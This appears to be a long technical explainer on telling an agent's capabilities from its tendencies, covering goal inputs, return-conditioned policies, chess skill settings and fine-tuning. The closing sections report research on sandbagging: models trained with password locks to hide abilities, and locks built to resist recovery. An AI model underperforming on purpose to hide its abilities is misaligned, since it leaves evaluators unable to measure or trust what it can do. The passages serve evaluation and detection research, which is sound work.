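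The tester repeats the question with different values of k. If the gate opens half the time, the bets have these chances of success:

| k | At most k openings (turn left) | More than k openings (turn right) | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Right |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when k is 12 or 13. Dividing k by the 25 attempts gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, close to the true 0.5. If the gate opened 30% of the time, the agent would switch at 7, for an estimate of 0.28. The tester only needs to see whether the agent first turns left or right each time, without watching it pull the lever.

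Richens and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed a certain size:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent must complete in order. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (return to the lever and pull it, then get the required result) and the first turn adds one, so a goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 80% of the best possible agent's.

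For p = 0.5 and no failures, a depth of 51 gives a maximum error of √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10. A depth of 201, or 100 attempts, gives √(0.5 / 200) = 0.05. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it achieves goals with only half the best possible probability, the maximum error at depth 51 rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

The bound is less informative about rare events. For an effect with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore be very good at these goals without having learned that a floor tile gives way once in a hundred steps.

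If an agent pursues only goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices give no information about these probabilities. Suppose two levers open the same gate equally often, and the goal is for the gate to be open on the next step. Pulling either lever is the best choice whether the gate opens 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues use cases like this to prove that even a perfect agent's choices can't be used to bound any of the probabilities, so the agent need not have learned them.

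The researchers also tested a simpler version of their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 situations and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method may work more widely than the proof guarantees. But the researchers built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents without an explicit model.

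*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to worlds the agent can't fully see. But if every situation looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so a tester can't recover them from its choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goal from its competence. Their theorem doesn't apply here because the tester supplies the goal and assumes the agent is competent. The tester can then work out what the agent must have learned about its world, but not what it tends to do. The agent turns left or right because that direction gives it a better chance of reaching the goal, and any other competent agent would do the same. When two actions are equally good, the agent may tend to choose one of them, but this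 method doesn't show which.

The method can't prove ignorance either, because an agent that has learned how often the gate opens might still plan badly and make the wrong bet. It also works only on agents that accept long either-or goals. Some RL agents take goals written in formal logic, which can express these, but others accept only a target square or pose.

### Lifting a shutter

A controller can be capable of a task but fail at it when given the task through its goal input. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) tried to get BFM-Zero to lift a sliding shutter in simulation, pass under it and stand up on the other side. They didn't retrain the network, whose original training had involved no interaction with objects.

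Even a reward couldn't express this task. BFM-Zero's backward network receives only the position and movement of the robot's own body, so its output is the same whether the shutter is open or closed. The situations stored from training contain no shutter, so a reward for a raised shutter would be zero in all of them, and the resulting command would also be zero. A reward also produces a single command for the whole task, but the robot has to put its palms under the shutter, lift it, duck through and stand up, in that order.

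Instead, Swaminathan and colleagues searched for a sequence of commands. At each decision, a program simulated 1,024 possible commands for 0.8 seconds each, in four rounds, using the best results of one round to guide the next. The robot followed the best command for 0.4 seconds, and then the search started again. The program scored the results using simulator information that BFM-Zero didn't receive, such as the height of the shutter.

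They compared two ways to propose commands. Direct search made random changes to the 256 numbers in the latent command. Latent Jacobian Steer made random changes to the target positions of the robot's 29 joints, then calculated a change in the command that would roughly produce them:

Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹Δu

Δu is the proposed change to the joint targets, and Δz is the change to the command. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each joint target responds to a small change in each number of the command. Jᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. The damping λ prevents huge changes to the command where the joint targets hardly respond. With both methods, the frozen network still produced every movement. For comparison, the researchers also tried overriding the joint targets directly.

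| How the search proposed changes | Completed, single search | Completed, with retries and varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| Joint changes converted into commands | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Random changes to the command | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Joint changes that overrode the controller | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In nine of the ten single runs with direct search, the robot never got its palms properly under the shutter. The same network, BFM-Zero, given the same kind of input, did the task in seven of ten runs when the search proposed commands differently. Direct search also succeeded in six of ten runs with retries, and in three of ten single runs with a different search algorithm. A tester who ran only the first set would probably have concluded that BFM-Zero couldn't do the task.

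This is probably because some changes to the command move the joints a lot and others hardly at all. Random changes therefore mostly move the body in a few ways, which may not include getting both palms under an edge. Converting joint changes into commands evens this out. The number of successes still depends on the settings, and quadrupling the damping reduced it from seven to two.

Swaminathan and colleagues found a similar difference with a goal-conditioned policy for a robot hand, whose goal input has only six numbers. Their method completed 31 of 40 assembly runs, compared with 21 for a direct search over goals. The gap was largest in screwing a leg into place, where their method scored nine out of ten and the direct search scored three.

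The ability to complete the whole task belongs to the controller and the search program together. One could credit the search alone, as we credit a pianist rather than the piano, because the search looks ahead in a simulator and people defined the stages of the task. But the controller contributes more than a piano does. Its coordination seems to be necessary, since overriding its joint targets never worked. In the best single run, the robot crawled under the shutter but failed to stand up.

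The choice of controller may matter too. Swaminathan and colleagues tried several search methods on SONIC, a controller that is very good at copying recorded motions, but SONIC never got past the first stage of the task. At best, it raised the shutter to 0.415 m, short of the required 0.75 m. However, they tested it from only one random starting point, and another search method might succeed with SONIC too.

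### What the goal leaves open

Once the tester has supplied a goal, the agent's propensities can still show in whatever the goal doesn't specify, such as the route it takes or the way it moves. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of Meta Motivo with clips of agents trained separately for each reward. The separate agents earned more reward, but the judges thought both completed the tasks about equally often. The judges found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the separate agents more human-like in 4%.

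Tirinzoni and colleagues blame underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forward, for example, may not depend on what the arms do. Meta Motivo's training also encouraged its movements to resemble those in about 29 hours of human recordings, so it could default to human-like movement where the reward left details unspecified.

A style of movement is a propensity only if the controller could have moved differently, which the judges' comparison didn't test. Swaminathan and colleagues came closer to testing this. They searched for commands that would get BFM-Zero over a hurdle, then repeated the search with a penalty for movements that didn't look human. With the penalty, the same network typically used about 30% less mechanical power at each stage, though it completed eight of ten runs instead of ten. The controller could therefore move less forcefully. But the search chose the commands in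 both cases, so the style reflects the search as well as the controller.

Chance can also affect the style of a movement. When Li and colleagues repeatedly translated the same arm-raising reward into commands, BFM-Zero raised its arms in several different ways. A tester should translate a reward many times before calling one of the resulting behaviours a tendency.

A goal also often leaves side effects unspecified, and a goal input makes them easier to test. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the same square, and an agent taking one of them would knock over a vase in its way. The tester can first set squares along each route as goals to check that the agent can take both, then make the vase the goal to check that the agent can detect it. Finally, the tester can set the shared destination as the goal and swap the vase between the routes at random. If the agent then knocks over the vase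 in 90 of 100 runs, inability is a poor explanation.

Goals outside the training data, especially impossible ones, can also reveal propensities. If no action can achieve the goal, the goal doesn't make any action a mistake, so what the agent does depends on its habits. When Li and colleagues gave BFM-Zero a pose that the robot couldn't physically adopt, the robot settled into a natural pose close to the target. Another controller might have pushed the robot towards the target until it fell over.

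An unfamiliar goal may also just make the network's output erratic. The tester can check for this by making small changes to the goal. If the robot settles into a similar, stable pose each time, it probably has a consistent tendency. If its behaviour changes erratically, the goal input may have stopped working as an instruction. The same check would suit return-conditioned policies, because a tester can request a score the agent never obtained in training.

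## Can a requested score or skill level stand in for one?

A return-conditioned policy takes a number as its extra input, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes a pose or a place. The tester enters the total reward that the agent should collect, and the agent is supposed to collect exactly that much. Because of how developers train these policies, entering a very high number often doesn't work as a way to tell the agent to do its best.

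### Training on labelled episodes

The training data consists of recorded episodes, which can come from experts, beginners or an agent acting at random. Developers label each step with the reward the agent collected from then until the end of the episode. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label, so even a bad episode is a useful example of how to get a low score.

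At test time, the tester enters the desired return in place of the label. If the tester enters 10 and the first action earns 3, the program lowers the desired return to 7 for the next step.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. In one test, the agent earned a reward for reaching a door, but only if it had picked up a key two rooms earlier. The training data was 10,000 episodes of random actions, which rarely lead to the reward. A network that imitated these episodes without using the labels succeeded 1.6% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when success was requested, because the request led it to imitate the few episodes that had earned the reward.

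Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return in Atari video games and in simulated walking and running bodies. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated in every task, and matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the submarine game Seaquest, the Decision Transformer could even respond to requests above the best return in its training data. That best return was probably low, since the data was a 1% sample of another agent's practice and the Decision Transformer's reported score was only 2.5 on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer.

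### Networks that ignore the request

Later tests gave worse results. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) asked each network for seven equally spaced returns, covering most of the range in its training data. They scaled the lowest request to 0 and the highest to 100, then measured the average gap between the requested and achieved returns. An agent that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

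| Task | Training data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | A half-trained agent's whole practice | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | One half-trained agent | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Ant | A half-trained agent's whole practice | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 1% of an agent's practice | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 1% of an agent's practice | 42.5 | 21.0 |

On HalfCheetah, both networks followed requests well when the data covered an agent's whole training run, but not when all the episodes came from one half-trained agent. This is probably because a single agent's returns vary mostly by chance, so the labels don't correspond to different ways of behaving.

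In the Ant task, Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to the network's attention scores, which set how much each part of the input affects the next action. The scores add up to 1, and the Decision Transformer gave most of that total to the situations and little to the requested returns. It collected reward at about the same rate whatever return was requested, and went well past every target. The Return-Aligned version processes the requested returns separately, so the network can't give all its attention to other inputs.

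*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested a wider range of requested scores, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. On HalfCheetah, the Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error was 30.9 when trained on one half-trained agent's practice data and 29.2 when trained on episodes from a single half-trained agent. An agent that always scores 50 would have an error of about 29 if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Decision Transformer therefore hardly responded to the requested score, although the 2021 paper had reported an almost perfect match.

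The range of requests may explain part of this conflict. The half-trained agents scored about a third of what an expert did, so many of the requests in Yang and Zhang's tests were probably higher than anything in the data. The Return-Aligned version's error on the practice data was 50.2 in Yang and Zhang's tests and 1.8 in Tanaka and colleagues' own, though the two papers also measured error differently. Testers who report that an agent follows requests should therefore state the range of requests they tested.

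Two of the six networks compared, QT and QCS, were among the best at getting high scores but had the largest average errors. Their training pushes them towards the most valuable action whatever the request, so they are bad at doing the task less well when asked.

Yang and Zhang's method, Q-Align, uses a critic, a second network that estimates the return an action will lead to. Training penalises the policy whenever a higher request produces an action that the critic rates lower. Q-Align's average error over nine datasets was 9.0, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and with Q-Align it ran faster when the request was higher. Yang and Zhang could therefore use the request to set its speed. On a benchmark that penalises missing a target speed, the policy scored −142 without having trained on it. The Decision Transformer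 scored −765, and methods trained on the benchmark scored between −39 and −274.

### Asking for 20 and getting 2

Even a network that responds perfectly to its input may do badly when asked for a high return. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. The training data contains 1,000 episodes, half with each action.

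| Requested return | Recorded episodes with that return | What the policy does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50, all gambles | Always gambles | 2 |
| 5 | 500, all safe | Always plays safe | 5 |
| 0 | 450, all gambles | Always gambles | 2 |
| 10 | None | Unpredictable | Between 2 and 5 |

The tester who asks for 20, the highest score, gets 2, the same as a tester who asks for nothing. The policy copies what agents did in the episodes that paid 20 rather than working out how to earn it, and all of those agents had gambled and been lucky.

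*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula that such a policy learns from unlimited data:

P(action | request) = P(action) × P(request | action) / P(request)

All the probabilities on the right come from the recorded episodes. For the gamble and a request of 20, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. If the recorded agents had gambled only 1% of the time, it would give 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.001, which is still 1. A policy asked for 20 would then always gamble, even though the agents it learned from almost never did.

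More data doesn't solve this problem. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) trained a Decision Transformer to make a tile worth 128 in the puzzle game 2048, which involves chance. At its best setting, the model succeeded 57% of the time. Training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference.

The remedy was to change each episode's label from its own return to the average return of similar episodes. A network groups the episodes by how the agent behaved, without using the chance events that followed. In the gambling example, every safe episode would have the label 5 and every gamble the label 2, so requesting the highest available label would produce the safe choice, which is better on average. In the game 2048, this raised the success rate to 81%. In Connect Four, the relabelled network could reliably win or lose depending on the request.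 Its wins on request would show that it could play, even though a tester who saw only its losses might think it couldn't.

### When no request gets the best result

In the gambling example, the tester could find the best result by trying every request. That doesn't always work. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in here, a good action pays 1 nine times in ten and a bad action pays 1 one time in ten. Both otherwise pay 0, and the recorded agents chose the bad action 90% of the time. If the tester asks for 1, the probability of the good action is

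0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The policy averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The recorded agents' tendency to choose the bad action exactly offsets the good action's better odds. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the policy choose the good action about 1% of the time.

A tester could get better performance from the network by comparing its action probabilities under the two requests. When the request changes from 0 to 1, the good action's probability rises from about 1% to 50%, and the bad action's falls from about 99% to 50%. Dividing each action's probability under request 1 by its probability under request 0 cancels the recorded agents' habits and leaves only how strongly the action is linked to winning. A simple program that chose the action with the largest ratio would pick the good one every time and average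 0.9. The network had therefore learned enough to do well, although no single request made it do so.

### Gaps in the data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the achieved return can fall short of the request:

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that a step turns out differently from usual is at most ε, and a share of at least α of the recorded episodes from each starting point achieved the requested return. The result assumes unlimited data and a requested return that falls as the agent collects reward.

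If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy achieves any return that appears in the data for its starting point. Otherwise, the guarantee is weaker for returns that are rarer in the data. With 10 steps and ε = 0.001, requesting a return that one episode in ten achieved gives a maximum shortfall of 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a possible return of 10. For a return that only one in a hundred achieved, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible return.

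Unlimited data is also a generous assumption. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a fully predictable task with H steps in which learning to follow any useful request takes around 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

The data may also contain all the parts of a good solution but no episode that combines them. Suppose some recorded mouse runs start in room A and pass through room B to a dead end, while others start in B and reach the cheese. Together the runs cover the whole route from A to the cheese, but no run from A earned the reward. If the tester asks for the cheese from A, the training has not linked that request to heading for B. Many other RL methods can combine the two halves of the route, because they estimate each room's value separately and would learn that B has a high value.

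An agent's failure to reach a high requested return is weak evidence that it can't. The agent may be imitating actions that earned a high return only by luck, it may have no suitable episodes to imitate, or its behavior may barely depend on the requested return.

Requests for a score higher than any in the data are especially hard to interpret. The formula gives 0/0, because P(request | action) and P(request) are both 0, so the network's behaviour depends on how it extrapolates. Developers still commonly enter such requests when they want the highest score. Yang and Zhang prove, under idealised assumptions, that as the request increases, a Q-Align network approaches the action its critic rates highest. In the gambling example, an accurate critic would rate the safe action at 5 and the gamble at 2, so an enormous request would lead to the safe action. A high request can therefore mean "do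 your best" if training gives it that meaning and the critic is accurate.

For other networks, the tester should try many requests, plot the return achieved for each, and choose the request with the highest return. They should then rerun that request on new episodes, because the highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

### Skill level as the input

Maia-2 takes a skill rating instead of a return, with 11 settings from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Jiao and colleagues trained probes that decoded 172 chess concepts about equally well at every setting, and a retrained output layer found most of the best moves even at the lowest ratings. A low rating therefore seems to change how the network uses information about the board rather than remove it. Jiao and colleagues also ran several controls to test other explanations.

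Each setting had its own set of probes, so the network might have stored the concepts in a different form at each one. To check, the researchers applied each probe to the other settings without retraining it. Probes from the top setting were still about 93% accurate at the bottom setting, compared with about 96% for the bottom setting's own probes, so the form was mostly the same.

The new output layer might also have learned from the low-rated examples in its training. When Jiao and colleagues trained it only on activity from the top setting, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest ratings, compared with 82.8% when trained on every setting.

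Jiao and colleagues also checked whether retraining had simply produced a better general chess player. They tested each concept's retrained output layer on positions chosen for other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original one. Each retrained layer is specialized, for example in rescuing a threatened piece on one particular square.

They also tried steering Maia-2, which means changing the network's internal activity while it runs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into thousands of simpler features, and amplified the features most closely linked to a concept. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 42.7% without retraining. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

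| Rating | Unchanged | Steering towards the concept | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its top setting, so these percentages don't describe the model's ordinary play, and the study can't show any ability beyond that of the top setting.

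The retraining covered only the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. It also used information that a player wouldn't have, because each specialist layer received only positions where its concept mattered. In a real game, somebody would have to decide which layer to use before every move, and making that decision is a large part of playing chess well.

The success of a new output layer also doesn't show that the original one causes the weak play. The rating enters the network earlier, in both of its transformer blocks, and the output layer doesn't receive it separately. The 172 concepts describe only features of the current board, such as an attacked queen or a pinned knight, so the probes didn't measure the network's ability to look several moves ahead, which the low setting might still reduce.

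### A skill level that nobody entered

A chess network can also play at a particular skill level without a rating input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games. Strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating the players' skill helps with prediction. A probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

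Karvonen then calculated a "skill vector" by averaging the network's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The larger network played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level with the vector added, 5,000 with it subtracted and 5,000 with no change. In a second set of matches, every game began with 20 random moves. A draw counted as half a win.

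| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | No change | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Adding the vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6 in games with a random start. It made little difference in games from the normal starting position, perhaps because the average game in the training data was already played at a higher level than the network could reach.

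The network probably predicted more bad play because 20 random moves look like the work of very bad players. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. An evaluator who tested the network only on these positions would have seen a win rate of 16.7% and might have concluded that it couldn't play them well. Much of the weakness was a prediction about the players, but some may be inability, because even with the vector added the network won less often after a random start than from the normal position.

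The 43.2% is also the best result from several versions of the intervention, which differed in strength and in the layers they changed. If the vector is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters.

### Many policies in one network

Yang and Zhang describe an ideal return-conditioned network as a family of policies, one for each request. Maia-2 can likewise be thought of as a family of 11 players if both sides have the same rating. Capability is then fairly easy to define as the best result over all settings. By that standard, Maia-2 can find the best move in every position that Jiao and colleagues selected, because its top setting does.

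The highest setting may not give the best result, as the gambling example shows, and a different kind of intervention might get better performance from the network than any setting does. A tester should therefore treat the best result across all settings as a lower bound on what the network can do.

Propensity is harder to define because it depends on which setting counts as normal. Suppose a network blunders in 80% of a set of positions at its beginner setting and 10% at its expert setting. If 70% of users choose the beginner setting, it blunders 59% of the time overall. If only 30% do, it blunders 31% of the time. The network is the same in both cases, and only the users' choices differ. A company could sell it with the rating preset to 1500, but that default would be a property of the product, much as the threshold for reporting disease is set by the hospital.

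Some tendencies are the same at every setting, so a tester can report them without choosing a default. Maia-2 would have one if it usually castled on the same side at all 11 ratings, in positions where castling on either side was equally good. (Whether an imitator's tendencies are its own or those of the people it imitates is a separate dispute.) A network that behaves the same way whatever score or skill level is requested has in effect only one setting, and its usual behaviour is its default. The Decision Transformer came close to this in Yang and Zhang's HalfCheetah tests. Karvonen's network has no setting to choose, but its default changes with the game so far. A tester can measure how it tends to play after a normal opening or after 20 random moves, but has to say which.

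## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach a new one?

A tester can enter a goal, a score or a skill rating only if the developers built the network to accept one. Fine-tuning works on almost any network whose weights the tester can change. It requires a training signal, some way of telling better outputs from worse ones, but not a shared language. The tester could reward the maze agent for reaching a blue exit, give the X-ray classifier more labelled X-rays, or correct a weather model with yesterday's temperatures.

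If the network still fails after fine-tuning, it may lack the ability, or the training may have been unsuitable. If it succeeds, the training may have brought out an ability it already had (elicitation) or taught it a new one.

### When failure shows inability

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety organisation, sets out when fine-tuning can put an upper limit on how well a model will perform in use. The tester fine-tunes the model on one set of tasks and measures it on another. A poor final score reflects a real limit if three premises hold:

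1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming in training lowers the model's reward or raises its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are.
3. Whenever underperforming has this cost, training removes it.

The first premise can fail when there are few training tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training never corrects the underperformance. The same could happen with a maze agent that can open doors but never does. If 1% of mazes have doors, the chance that 100 randomly chosen training mazes include none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With robots, the training and test tasks often differ by design, because engineers train in a simulator and test on a real machine.

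The second premise fails when the network can do better than the people who supply its training answers. Suppose an X-ray classifier detects early signs of a disease that radiologists miss. Fine-tuning on the radiologists' labels would give it a higher loss whenever it was right and they were wrong. Human demonstrations may also suit a machine badly. Redwood Research mentions a set of research-engineering tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so copying the humans might have made the agents worse. Games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, however strong the player is.

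The third premise is the weakest for RL agents, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose an agent must turn right at five blue doors in a row to earn any reward, and it turns right at each only one time in 100. It will succeed in one episode in ten billion, so training will almost certainly never reward it. A tester can suggest a strategy to a chatbot in words and check that the model follows it. For the maze agent, the tester could instead start episodes just before the fifth door, where one try in 100 succeeds, and gradually move the start back.

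Fine-tuning may also fail to bring out abilities that didn't come directly from training. A robot controller with a memory might learn over several hours to compensate for a worn joint, although its training episodes lasted only minutes. Redwood Research points out that the usual training methods for networks with memory often break down over long sequences. The tester might therefore be unable to train the controller to show a skill it already has.

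### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each language model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a secret password and a much weaker one otherwise. The password let them confirm that the ability was there. They then tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password.

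On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution. Image classifiers may also need many demonstrations, since their labels are just as short.

The quality of the training signal mattered too. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked models did better than it did but often fell well short of their own performance with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap, so the second premise failed.

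Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any examples. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model's visible attempts were sometimes correct. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that could solve hardly any of the problems. When the locked model had learned to produce random text, RL recovered nothing.

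In an experiment closer to a system without language, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply 32 simple functions to lists of four numbers. For half of the functions, the networks left the numbers unchanged unless given the password. The researchers locked some networks after they had learned all the functions and trained others with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which suggests that abilities hidden late in training are easier to recover than abilities hidden from the start.

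Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The lock also spread to subjects the researchers had left out of the training that created it, and fine-tuning on one of those was not very effective.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested fine-tuning on models designed to be hard to catch. One correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but demonstrations of tasks on which the models already did their best were ineffective. This is evidence that the first premise is necessary.

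Fine-tuning on Taylor and colleagues' single demonstration also improved some models that weren't hiding an ability. An improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

Other researchers have made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a lock that reroutes a network's internal activity, and only fine-tuning recovered the network's programming ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an edit to internal activity that matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models but failed on models with the rerouting lock. Fine-tuning also has limits. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that some newer test models keep withholding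 answers after training on unrelated text.

Nearly all this evidence comes from language models, but the experimental design would work without language. A researcher could train a maze agent to go for the cheese only when a red square appears in the corner of the picture, then try to recover the skill without the square.

### Training a new network for comparison

Suppose a network can do a task after fine-tuning. To estimate how much the fine-tuning taught it, the tester can train a second network of the same design in the same way, starting from random weights. If the second network needs far more examples, the first had probably learned something useful for the task before fine-tuning.

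The head start may not be the ability in question. The X-ray classifier that relied on a hospital's mark needed 50 more examples in the earlier illustration, and a new network needed 50,000. But the classifier had already seen thousands of X-rays, which would help it with any task involving X-rays. A second comparison, with a network that learned to find broken ribs, can measure that advantage. The number for the rib network is invented too:

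| Starting network | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 50,000 |
| Trained to find broken ribs | 2,000 |
| The classifier being tested | 50 |

The classifier needs one-thousandth as many examples as the new network. Familiarity with X-rays explains a factor of 25 (50,000 / 2,000). The remaining factor of 40 (2,000 / 50) probably reflects something the classifier had already learned about this disease. If the rib network had needed only 60 examples, the tester would have had almost no evidence that the classifier knew anything about the disease.

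These comparisons are practical for maze agents and small chess networks, but training a large language model from scratch is very expensive. Researchers can instead compare existing models of different sizes. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions greatly improved the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the 29 solutions had taught reasoning from scratch, the smaller models should arguably have gained more. However, a larger model might also learn more from the same examples, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with random weights.

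### Measuring what the training taught in bits

Counting examples treats them all as equally informative, although one worked solution can contain far more information than one label. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information directly. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much a network has learned from its training data that also helps it with new data:

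EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the network first trains on it. In bits, that loss is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the correct label. L_test is the finished network's average loss on new examples.

The formula describes how many bits it takes to send a message. Suppose Alice has a set of X-rays with their labels, while Bob has the same X-rays without labels. They start with identical networks. Alice sends Bob one label at a time, and after each one they both train their networks on it in the same way. A label takes almost no bits to send if the network predicts it confidently, and many if it is surprising. The sum in brackets is the length of Alice's message. The second part is the number of bits needed to send n new labels using the finished network, and subtracting it from the sum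 gives the amount of information the network has absorbed.

When fine-tuning elicits an ability, the EDL can be tiny. Suppose the classifier already contains eight rules for deciding who is ill, and before training it treats each as equally likely to be the one the tester wants. Only one rule classifies the first patient as ill, so the classifier gives the label "disease" a probability of 1/8, and encoding that label takes −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. After training on it, the classifier uses only that rule. If the rule is always right, encoding later labels takes no bits and L_test is 0, so the EDL stays at 3 bits however many more examples the tester adds.

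Teaching a new ability takes more bits than revealing an existing one. Suppose a new network has to learn 100 signs, each of which means either "disease" or "no disease". Every X-ray shows one sign at random, and the network learns what a sign means the first time it sees it. Until then it guesses, with a loss of 1 bit. After 100 X-rays, the network will on average have seen 63.4 of the signs, for a total loss of 63.4 bits. It still guesses on 36.6% of new X-rays, so L_test is 0.366 bits and the EDL is 63.4 − 100 × 0.366 = 26.8 bits.

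The table continues both examples:

| Training examples | Elicited: total bits | Elicited: bits per example | Taught: total bits | Taught: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 9.2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 26.8 | 0.27 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.02 | 54.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.006 | 96.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

Donoway and colleagues look for this difference in shape. The bits per example fall from the start with elicitation, but with teaching they can rise at first, because the network has to train on many of the signs before it does well on new X-rays. They then fall once most examples repeat what it has already learned.

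Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task that used the skill, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

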